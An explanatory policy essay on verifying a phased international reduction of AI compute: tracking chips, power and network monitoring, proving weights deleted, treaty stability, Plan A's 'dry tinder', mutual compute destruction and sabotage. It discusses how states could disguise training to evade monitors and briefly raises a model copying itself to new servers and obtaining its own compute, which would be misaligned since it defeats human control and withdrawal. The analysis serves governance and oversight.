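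The most detailed study is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. It describes six layers of verification, which are largely separate ways to catch a violation. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The study covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on work of that size, but they expect cheats to get round the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress.

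A country that plans to cheat will lie about whatever inspectors check least well. If inspectors catch 90% of false claims about chips but only 10% of false claims about deleted models, a country that wants to keep a forbidden model has a 90% chance of getting away with it, and adding chip inspectors wouldn't lower that chance.

### Finding undeclared chips

Sales records are the best place to start. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that public sources already link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and about 3.4 million belong to other owners, including some small known firms. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further investigation. That is only 5% of the total but enough for several frontier training runs, and hidden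 chips matter more as the declared stock shrinks.

Satellites can find the large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts supplies roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Large sites are easier to spot mostly because of their cooling. A site of that size needs cooling towers or big water chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

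The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis and applies only if the owner isn't hiding anything. If the owner is hiding something, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records can narrow the search if the utility cooperates. Unlike most businesses, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. According to a 2023 estimate, the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

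Verification eventually requires people to inspect sites in person. In a challenge inspection, one party demands access to a suspected site, and six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such visits. The notice period largely determines what inspectors can find. With 24 hours' notice, an owner could stop a program or drive away with 16 chips, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered. Removing 10,000 H100s would be much harder, because they fill about 1,250 servers and need a power supply and cooling plant that the owner couldn't remove overnight. Inspectors who give a day's notice could therefore catch a large hidden cluster, but not a forbidden job in progress.

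Military sites will be the hardest to verify. Barnett notes that even a state with no large clusters at its secret bases would have to convince its rivals of that. The United States and the Soviet Union set some precedent by accepting intrusive visits to nuclear sites under START. In nuclear arms control, host-country officials accompany inspectors throughout their visits, which limits what else the inspectors can learn.

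Inspectors would need to make this search only once if they could track every new chip from the factory to a registered site. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible today.

Insiders may also know about a site that no satellite could find. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. If each of n people has an independent chance q of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one of them does is

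1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each person independently has a 1% chance of exposing a secret project, a project of 287 people has a 94% chance of exposure, but a team of 20 has only an 18% chance. Real colleagues don't decide independently, and a government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely. To improve the odds, Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, meet inspectors regularly in person, and receive rewards for accurate reports. A government could set this up quickly and fairly cheaply. It will work less well if AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know what is going on.

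### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are running. The most direct evidence would come from chip-based attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the code and data it has processed. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced some of the necessary features. The UK's AI Security Institute has used similar features in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

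These features would have to withstand years of attacks by a government that has the chips in its own buildings. Their record isn't encouraging. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high official certification. If the chips now in use proved insecure, they would need to be replaced, which would cost about $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

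Much of the recent testing has therefore used sensors that the operator doesn't control. During training of a large model, power use drops about once a second, each time the chips stop computing to exchange results. Inference handles many unrelated requests, so its power use has no such regular pattern.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. A hardened detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, even without examples of the disguise being tested. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also used an H200, so it is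 unclear how well these results apply to other chips.

Putting a probe on every chip would take millions of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one power meter could monitor a whole data centre. On simulated data, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of samples. Only one of eight disguises worked well, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples. With a full day of readings, the method still caught at least 87% of the runs using that disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result to between 1.9 and 3.7 times the normal amount.

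Too many false alarms could make such a system unusable. A day contains 288 five-minute samples, so a 1% false-alarm rate per sample would produce about three false alarms per site every day. With the daily test, 1,000 sites would produce about one a day in total, which inspectors could follow up. But these results come from a model of a data centre, and other work with a regular cycle can also trigger the alarm. The meter also can't distinguish permitted training runs from prohibited ones.

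Measuring how much work the chips do is harder than recognising what type of work it is. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work even a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. The energy used per operation varies, and the site's operator controls most of what affects it. Based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, the paper puts the worst case at 116% of the declared capacity, which can exceed 100% because some kinds of arithmetic run faster than others. A schedule designed to cheat could hide at least 41%. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the figure falls to 5.9% in the most restricted case. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, that would still leave room to hide the work of about 5,900.

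Network monitoring could close part of this gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The operator stores the data. Inspectors later choose fingerprints at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a sealed facility that reruns the work and compares the results. By the same formula as for whistleblowers, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

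Optical splitters would let the operator see every fingerprint that inspectors receive, so neither side would have to trust a processor that the other controls. The gateway is still only a specification, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration unit in a few months. It would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out of the building over the monitored cables, but it wouldn't prevent the run itself.

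Human auditors can follow up on something odd, which a fixed test can't do. Barnett suggests resident inspectors modelled on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic. But those evaluators don't represent a rival state. A Chinese auditor with an employee's access to OpenAI could learn a lot about building better models. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much information auditors receive, or physically isolating those who volunteer for the job. AI auditors might eventually replace human ones, since inspectors could wipe an AI system's memory afterwards, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

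| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Cost or intrusion | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Usable now | Low; owners disclose purchases | Smuggled chips |
| Satellite images | Usable now for large sites | Low; needs no permission | Sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Challenge inspections | Established in arms control, untried for AI | High, especially at military sites | Jobs that stop before inspectors arrive |
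| Whistleblower programmes | Could start quickly | Low cost; some risk of leaks | Small, loyal teams |
| Chip-based attestation | Not secure enough against a state | May require new chips | Flaws in the chips |
| Power meters | Tested on single chips and in simulation | From one meter per site to one per chip | Some disguised runs; small jobs |
| Network gateways | Design only | Large stores of traffic; a sealed facility | Work whose results stay in the building |
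| Embedded auditors | Starting inside companies | High; exposes trade secrets | Anything staff manage to keep from them |

### Keeping retired chips retired

Retired chips are easier to check because inspectors know which ones to watch. They can record each chip's identity at the data centre, follow the chip to a storage site or shredder, and install tamper-evident cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips all the way from manufacture to destruction.

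Suppose a store holds 100,000 chips. If 1% are missing or fake, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are, inspectors have to check 3,000 for the same chance. The smaller sample might be good enough for a single store, but with 100 such stores, losses of just under 1% at each could add up to nearly 100,000 chips.

These tools are mature, and they cost little compared with the chips. The weak point is the handover, when an owner could hand in broken chips and keep the working ones, so inspectors should test that chips work when they arrive. Stored chips also need guarding for as long as the treaty lasts, whereas a chip needs no further monitoring once inspectors have watched it being destroyed.

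### Proving that a model is gone

A deleted model leaves almost nothing to inspect. Ten thousand chips need ten megawatts and a large cooling plant, but the weights of a large open model occupy only about a terabyte. A 100-gigabit link, which is typical at the edge of a data centre, could transfer them in 80 seconds. Baker and colleagues base their system on accounting for compute rather than stored data, partly because stored data is so small.

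Training also routinely produces many copies of a model. Barnett explains that developers run many instances of the weights on different chips and save checkpoints, or snapshots of the model, throughout the run. To prove deletion, a country would have to account for every copy. If there are 500 copies and inspectors can be 99% sure that each is gone, the chance that all 500 are gone is less than 1%, assuming the uncertainties are independent.

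Even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run wouldn't prove that every copy of the weights had been deleted. Someone might physically extract the weights from the hardware, and the developer has the best opportunity to do so. Someone might also have copied them out before monitoring began. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Computer scientists can make a single device prove that it has erased its memory. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tested several methods meant for cheap internet-connected devices. An outside computer instructs the device to erase its memory and return a proof, which takes several seconds on slow hardware. Even if engineers adapted this to an entire data centre, it would prove only that those machines had been erased, and someone could still have a copy of the data on a drive elsewhere.

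Publishing a model's weights makes withdrawal close to impossible. If a developer has shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, although they would struggle to prove they had succeeded. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the authorities would have no list of who has them. A model that could copy itself to new servers and obtain its own computing power would be even harder to withdraw. Barnett cites a RAND report on countermeasures as extreme as shutting down the global internet, and thinks even those might fail.

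Preventing a capability is much easier than withdrawing it later. A treaty could still order a model's deletion, because the owner would lose any lawful use of the model and an employee who found a hidden copy would have a clear violation to report.

### Monitoring inference instead

If inspectors can't prove that no copies of a model remain, winding it down means stopping people from running it. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, but then a person or a program has to read users' requests. Checking that chips run only approved models is less intrusive, because a sealed facility can rerun a sample of requests on the approved model and compare the answers. The comparison is difficult because the same model can give slightly different answers each time. Barnett writes that chip monitoring in general still has to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

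Random checks are better at finding large-scale use than small jobs. The 3,200 checks would probably find a false record if one in a thousand were false, but would have only a 27% chance if one in ten thousand were. At a site that handles a billion requests a day, one in ten thousand is 100,000 requests. Monitoring might stop a company from using a withdrawn model for AI research across a whole data centre, but it probably wouldn't stop someone from using the model for one cyberattack.

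A model that needs ten chips could run on a cluster that is below the 16-chip registration limit and far too small for satellites to find. Inference-only chips would help if inspectors could check the built-in model at the factory, but older chips will be around for years. Governments can realistically hope to end large-scale use of a model, but not to eliminate every copy of it.

### Switching chips off under inspection

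If the two sides don't trust the monitoring, they can switch the chips off, as the draft by Scher and colleagues requires. Inspectors on site, or another approved method, would then continually confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even when other checks leave doubts, because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one point. Inspectors also don't need to see any software, so the owner reveals few secrets.

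Switching off the chips would end everything they were doing, including permitted services and safety research. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, switching off 30 million H100-equivalents would forgo about $1.4 billion a day. Paying inspectors would cost about $2 billion a year, which is less than two days of lost rent. This assumes 10,000 inspectors, since each of 1,000 sites would need two posts, one for each side, and it takes about five people to staff one post around the clock.

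It would be better to apply the rule one site at a time, because a government facing that loss might be tempted to accept weak monitoring instead. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would lose about $4.8 million in rent for each day it stayed off, so its owner would have a strong reason to accept a power meter or an auditor. Switching off declared chips would not stop undeclared ones, so the search for those would have to continue.

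### What to verify before the next cut

Neither side should begin another cut until inspectors have confirmed that:

1. Chipmakers' sales records match owners' declarations, apart from a remainder too small for a forbidden training run using current methods.
2. Every AI chip made since the last cut has reached a registered site.
3. Every registered site has working monitors that its operator doesn't control, and the compute they can't account for is much smaller than the next cut.
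4. Each side has handed over all the chips it promised, a random sample of them worked on arrival, and those in storage are still there.
5. Nobody has an unresolved challenge inspection or whistleblower report, or the chips in dispute are off.
6. Every registered site that could run a withdrawn model has inference monitoring, whatever its owner says about deletion.
7. Independent testers have recently tried to get hidden work past the monitors, and the monitors caught the share of attempts that both sides had agreed on.

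## Keeping a partial wind-down from collapsing

Inspectors can confirm what each side has done so far, but they can't predict what a government will do next year, when it may have new leaders or fear that a rival is pulling ahead. Reducing AI compute would take years, and for most of that time each side would still have enough chips to restart. Whether an agreement survives depends largely on what a government could gain by cheating and how soon the others could respond.

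### A test of whether cheating pays

Suppose a government that cheats gains G in every period until its rivals catch it after k periods. From then on it loses L in every period, for instance because they restart their own programmes or stop selling it chips. Both amounts are relative to what it would get by complying. The government also values each period a little less than the one before, by a factor δ. The total value of cheating is then

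[G × (1 − δ^k) − L × δ^k] / (1 − δ),

and compliance pays when this is zero or less, which means

δ^k ≥ G / (G + L).

With hypothetical values of G = 3, L = 1 and δ = 0.95, the right side is 0.75. The left side is 0.774 after five periods and 0.735 after six, so rivals have to catch a cheat within about five periods. Tripling the penalty would give them 13 periods. With the original penalty but a less patient government (δ = 0.8), they would have only one.

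The test fails if a government can gain a decisive lead by cheating before its rivals respond. With far more capable AI than anyone else, it might be able to ignore every penalty, so L would be zero. The right side of the formula would then be 1, and since δ^k is always below 1, the government would do better by cheating. An AI agreement therefore also requires that rivals be able to detect and stop a violation before the cheater could gain a decisive lead. The time needed to gain that lead depends on how many chips the cheater has hidden and how many legal chips it could divert to forbidden work.

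### Why deep cuts magnify hidden stock

Suppose two countries each declare 100 units of compute and one of them hides another 5. The country with hidden compute has 105 units against 100, an advantage of 5%. If both then cut their declared stock to 10, it has 15 against 10, an advantage of 50%. The example is hypothetical, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect close to 5% of the world's AI chips to remain unaccounted for.

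This limits how far the parties can safely cut. If inspectors can't rule out h hidden units, and each side will tolerate a rival's advantage of at most a fraction f, neither should go below h/f declared units. With 5 units in doubt and a tolerance of 10%, each side should stop at 50. Before the parties could safely go down to 10, inspectors would have to reduce the number in doubt to one.

Governments can start reducing that doubt before any treaty exists. Barnett suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing time instead, which would keep more of the world's chips in a few large data centres.

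The same arithmetic gives governments a reason to let declared compute grow. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), from a blog whose author helped write that plan, reports an estimate that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The hidden 1.5% would become about 13% of the total if the declared chips fell by 90%, but only about 0.015% if the declared chips grew a hundredfold.

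### Plan A and the dry tinder problem

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. The group wants the final stage of development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan slows development and includes a long freeze near the end, but it is not a wind-down because total compute grows enormously.

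Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them all into data centres that both countries can audit. In the early 2030s they allow more capable AI up to a shared limit, which they raise together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. Developers also have to publish their research.

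During the slowdown, most improvement in AI would come from more compute, because better methods leak more easily than chips do. Plentiful compute would also let developers choose safer but less efficient designs, such as very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't follow.

The drawback is what Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns about. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "dry tinder" for compute that builds up during a slowdown and could make development extremely fast if the deal failed. In the scenario, total compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and by about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about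 five times faster. If compute grows by a factor R, the speed-up is therefore

5^(log₁₀ R), or about R^0.7.

This gives a speed-up of 25 times by 2033 and about 600 times by 2040. At the 2040 rate, a process that would have taken a year would take less than a day.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* disputes these figures because some research steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment needs a week to give a result, more chips won't produce that result on the first day. The last column below shows the size of this effect if a tenth of the original year consists of steps that nobody can speed up.

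| When the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of a one-year explosion, on Forethought's figures | Length if a tenth of the work can't be sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100× | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 14 hours | 37 days |

The objection is a good one, and it matters for the stability test because rivals might detect and stop a 37-day sprint but would be unlikely to stop a 14-hour one. But nobody has measured how much AI research has to happen in sequence, so designing an agreement around the 37-day figure would be risky.

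Banned methods, as well as compute, could speed up a sprint by a country or company that cheats. Under Plan A, companies publish their new methods and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use, so a cheater could adopt all the banned ones at once. The number of countries and companies with enough chips for a fast sprint would also rise during the 2030s.

According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, *AI 2040* gives its proposed deal roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Spread evenly, that is a risk of about 6% a year, and it weakens the incentive to comply because the agreement may not last long enough to penalize a cheat. If the periods in the stability test are years, this risk reduces δ from 0.95 to about 0.89, and rivals have two years to catch a cheat instead of five.

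If a slow wind-down faced a similar risk, a ten-year schedule for retiring chips would have only about an even chance of finishing.

### Redirecting compute or retiring it

A slowdown can move chips from research to serving customers, or it can remove them. The two look similar while the agreement holds, but if it fails, chips that are still running could go back to research.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and uses 60% of them for AI research. An agreement limits research to 5 units. When it collapses some years later, research goes back to 60% of whatever compute then exists. The table compares three hypothetical cases:

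| | Total grows eightfold | Total stays the same | Total halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute before the agreement | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Research compute during the agreement | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total compute at the collapse | 800 | 100 | 50 |
| Research compute after the collapse | 480 | 60 | 30 |
| Jump when the agreement fails | 96-fold | 12-fold | 6-fold |

The comparison with the original 60 units matters most. If the total has grown eightfold, the collapse leaves the country with eight times the research compute it had before the agreement. By Forethought's rule, an explosion that would have taken a year without the agreement would then take under three months. If the total has halved, the country has half its original research compute, and the explosion would take about 19 months.

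This suggests a useful rule for each stage of a wind-down: if the agreement failed the next day, no party should be able to do more AI research than it could before the first cut. Retiring chips easily meets this rule as long as owners can't quickly take them back out of storage, while redirecting chips to other uses meets it only if the total number of chips stops growing. Better training methods can undermine either approach because they let a party do more research with the same chips.

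Redirected chips keep earning money, so their owners have less reason to fight the agreement. This may justify redirecting some compute in the early years. But if governments allow it, they should freeze the total on the first day.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A would make each country's AI compute easy for the other to disable or destroy. The United States would put nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from China, and Chinese chips without messages from the United States. If one side broke the deal, the other could withhold its messages and destroy the violator's data centres, knowing that its own would probably be destroyed in return.

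Each country would keep some compute in "cold storage", safe from attack, in roughly the proportions that existed before the deal. Forethought puts the split at 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. The United States would have 35% of the compute in use in 2040, and China would have 20%. If both sides carried out the threat, China would go from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

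Forethought sees three difficulties. Detecting cheating might take days, which could be too slow if the sprint is short. A cheating country could copy its models and methods out of the data centres before the attack, giving it a head start in the race to rebuild. The attack itself could take too long if that country sent troops to defend its sites or had secretly disabled the off-switches. Keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres would help, but a third major power complicates this. If Europe caught up and placed some sites near China and others near the United States, the United States couldn't destroy them all without Chinese help.

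Forethought worries most about whether a government would go through with destroying a cheat's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation makes each side hold back, but this plan depends on the honest side attacking, and the same fear would stop it. Chip factories and robot industries would also have to be destroyed, because otherwise the cheat could rebuild quickly. By the late 2030s, these could make up most of both economies.

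A leader would weigh a certain loss against an uncertain one. Suppose a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as losing the country's own data centres and factories. Destroying them makes sense only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. A president who thinks the danger is exaggerated wouldn't do it. Barnett is more optimistic about enforcement in general, arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to act against violators. That may be true of the leaders who sign an agreement, but their successors could be less worried.

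Forethought raises the option of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also make an accident more likely. Power meters still give false alarms, so any automatic system would need much stronger evidence before it attacked.

Withholding the encrypted messages is a better first response, because the other side can resume them if the alarm proves false. The parties could begin with the suspected site and shut down more only if the violation continued. The threat of destruction would then be a last resort. The parties would also need that threat less in a wind-down, because a smaller stock leaves less to destroy.

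### Keeping compute scarce instead

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, a hardware freeze that would ban new chips and factories and then let AI improve slowly through better methods. This would avoid most of the dry tinder, but better methods can leak to secret projects, and developers with limited compute might have to use designs that are harder to monitor.

Its best argument is that governments can build more compute later if they find they need it, but would struggle to get rid of what they have already built. If they build first and then discover that their inspections don't work, they have to persuade everyone to destroy very valuable data centres. Given how much is unknown about verification, this seems a strong reason to keep the stock of compute small at first.

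A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement proposed going further by dismantling the chip supply chain and many existing chips. He estimated that a country would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced AI again, which would leave time to revive a failed agreement. He doubted that regulators could slow research on methods by more than a factor of two. In his example, a regulator with 200 staff spends months finding out whether a foreign company's new training technique is dangerous, but competitors have already copied it.

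One of the plan's authors replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little in a world full of data centres, but if those were gone, the project might improve its methods by a factor of 10 or 100 over a decade and come close to automating AI research.

The commenter replied that he thought chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and that a secret project couldn't replace them. He put the chance that spies would discover the project above 70%, and expected other countries to bomb it if it was discovered. He added that a secret AI would find it hard to turn its advantage into power without large data centres or robot factories to seize, and that Plan A would have plenty of both.

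These answers make dismantling look safer than it does from the hidden-stock arithmetic alone. But they are guesses, and a patient government could leave some of its hidden chips switched off for years to reduce wear. The disagreement is mostly over which is more likely, a secret project or the collapse of the agreement. With the odds of collapse near 50% over ten years, collapse looks like the bigger problem, which is a reason to keep compute scarce.

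### Deciding what counts as a violation

Any threat of punishment needs a way to settle whether someone has broken the rules. According to the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A explains in detail how the two countries could destroy each other's compute, but barely explains how they would decide what to allow.

The essay takes its example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want it banned. The dispute reaches the two countries' presidents, who shout and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critic argues that treaties exist to avoid this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's procedure for trade disputes does. Governments would be reluctant to expose their economies to a rival without knowing what steps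 would come between a dispute and war.

A Plan A author replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He added that open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the current situation even if countries had to handle each dispute as it came.

The critic still objected that a government could use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain by provoking the destruction of both sides' data centres. An unstable leader might also use the threat on impulse. Governments would have to rely on experts who disagree with each other, because no signal reveals a dangerous AI project the way radar reveals an incoming nuclear missile.

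The reply is right that an imperfect agreement can beat having none, but the objection is serious for a wind-down because disputes would come up at every step. A minimal procedure for handling them would help a good deal. While a dispute lasted, the stricter of the two countries' rules could apply to both, stopping only the disputed activity. A joint panel would have a fixed time to investigate, and if it couldn't agree, the stricter rule would stay. Either country could abuse this by objecting to everything its rival did, but frivolous objections would hurt it too, since the same ban would apply to its own companies.

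### Sabotage and withdrawal

Sabotage is a related form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If a state appears to be making a bid for AI dominance, its rivals might secretly spoil its training runs or, in extreme cases, bomb its data centres. Supporters call this approach mutual assured AI malfunction. Barnett compares the military version to the most extreme efforts to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons.

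A saboteur damages the rival's compute and keeps its own, so it gives up less by carrying out the threat than it would under Plan A. The response can also be small, because ruining one training run may be enough of a warning. But the target never agreed to be vulnerable, and it can bury its data centres, defend its networks or retaliate elsewhere. It may also mistake a hardware fault for an attack. Sabotage works best against large projects that foreign spies can find, and it does little against a few chips running a stolen model.

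In a wind-down, sabotage is most useful as a backup for when inspections fail. It can delay a party that cheats while the others decide what to do. It can't replace an agreement because it doesn't give anyone a reason to retire chips.

A government may also leave openly. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted could last for decades, so some member will probably want to leave before it ends. A government that has lost faith in the agreement is more likely to cheat if it cannot leave, but a withdrawal clause that makes leaving easy gives it a legal route to breakout.

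How much warning other members get of a withdrawal depends on both the length of the notice period and what the departing government may do during it. Suppose notice lasts four months, as Finke proposes, and reinstalling stored chips takes two. The others get six months' warning before the chips are back in use if the departing government must keep them in storage until the notice expires, but only four if it can reinstall them in the meantime. Inspectors should therefore stay until the notice expires, and the other members should be free to suspend their next cuts as soon as they receive it.

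One country's departure shouldn't release all the others from their limits, as Japan's notice did under the Washington Naval Treaty. The remaining members could keep their limits for a fixed period, perhaps six months, while they negotiate with the departing country. Members would also have to decide in advance whether to tolerate forbidden training by a former member. If one such project could endanger everyone, the right to withdraw can't include a right to carry it out, and the withdrawal clause should state this.

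### When one country reduces alone

A government that can't get an agreement might consider cutting back anyway. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. If American development halted, it expects China to take about a year to catch up, longer than the current lead, because much of China's progress comes from training on American models' answers and using methods Americans discovered. Scher and colleagues estimated about half that time.

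The AI Futures Project's two figures together imply how fast China would move without American work to copy. Covering a gap of four to eight months in a year means going at between a third and two thirds of its present speed. If the United States slowed down instead of stopping, the time until China caught up would be

T = lead / (v − s) months,

where v is China's speed and s is the reduced American speed, both as fractions of the present pace. With a six-month lead and v at 0.5, a complete halt gives 12 months. Slowing to a quarter of the present pace gives 24. The second figure is somewhat optimistic, because even a slow American frontier would give Chinese companies something to copy.

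Either way, a country acting alone gets a year or two, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could last years or even decades. The group still considers a slowdown by one country worthwhile. China might follow because it also wants AI development to be safe, and American regulators would learn how to enforce limits before they had to negotiate any.

Weak security strengthens the case for slowing down. If China can steal a new model soon after an American company trains it, racing ahead doesn't create much of a lead. A company that slowed down while it improved its security might be further ahead when the most dangerous systems arrived than if it had raced.

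All this supports pacing, which the United States could end as soon as China came close to catching up. A country acting alone should not retire its chips, because it would take too long to get them back. Accumulated compute is also less of a concern over such a short period, because it has less time to build up. A single country should therefore redirect its research compute and keep the chips, while countries with a lasting agreement should retire them.

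### Losses that governments could not undo

Governments could restart a wind-down that fails, provided nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime. Barnett's analysis, published in August 2026, identifies 15 ways in which they could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Rating | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods keep improving; new kinds of AI need far less compute, or existing models become dangerous when they run for longer; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can survive and spread without human help |
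| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production; developers learn to train dangerous models across many small clusters; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes, for example through a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspections; governments fail to deter violations |

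The ratings are Barnett's judgments, but the pattern is plausible. Everything in the top row involves knowledge or software, which people can copy. Hardware problems are difficult to fix, but governments could still search for missing chips or bring new factories under control if they were willing to accept the political consequences.

Barnett finds that some of the reversible failures lead to worse ones, so they can still do permanent damage. If governments fail to punish violations, limits on research may break down. Researchers would then keep finding better methods, and nobody could erase that knowledge. If a state refuses inspections, someone may develop a catastrophically dangerous model there before diplomats can persuade the state to readmit inspectors.

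The order of the steps in a wind-down matters. The ban on the most dangerous training and the limits on research should begin on the first day and apply in full, because a lapse in either could be permanent. Governments can reduce the number of chips more slowly, because if those cuts stall for a year, they can still be resumed, though from a worse position.

Barnett warns that nobody knows where the points of no return are, such as how many untracked chips would be too many, so he advises governments to act early. A government considering whether to suspend a wind-down should apply the same caution. It can safely postpone delivering chips to storage, but it shouldn't relax the limits on training while it waits for negotiations to restart.

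## Who resists and why

Most opponents would rather a government never begin a wind-down than suspend one halfway. In 2026, people argued about slowing, pausing or regulating AI, not about retiring chips. A wind-down would probably meet more resistance than any of these because it would take away things that people already own or use.

Resistance can delay a cut or reverse one already made. While the stock of chips is growing, a delay means that governments have to remove more of them. If capacity rises 2.6-fold a year, then after a one-year delay governments would have to remove 62% of all chips just to return to the level at which they could have started. A reversal can be more dangerous than a delay, because one side may have given up chips while its rival is switching its own back on.

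### Governments and the fear of losing a lead

President Donald Trump has opposed a slowdown since 13 September, the day after Amodei called for one. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he told reporters "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", though he accepted a need for some regulation. Two weeks later he compared fears about AI to hoaxes. He also said he would rather not work with China on AI because the United States was so far ahead, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

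The best argument for Trump's position is that the United States would certainly lose ground by slowing down, while a rival might break its promise to do the same. The American lead is a matter of months, so misjudging China's intentions could quickly erase it. Amodei replied in the Los Angeles Times that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compared this to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other. His reply addresses a slowdown that both countries join, but not one the United States undertakes alone. Trump has ruled out both, although a joint agreement is the arrangement most likely to preserve the American lead.

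His administration has been less consistent than his speeches. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models, and White House officials reportedly urged OpenAI to restrict a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. A narrow cut that officials can justify on security grounds therefore seems more achievable under this president than a general slowdown.

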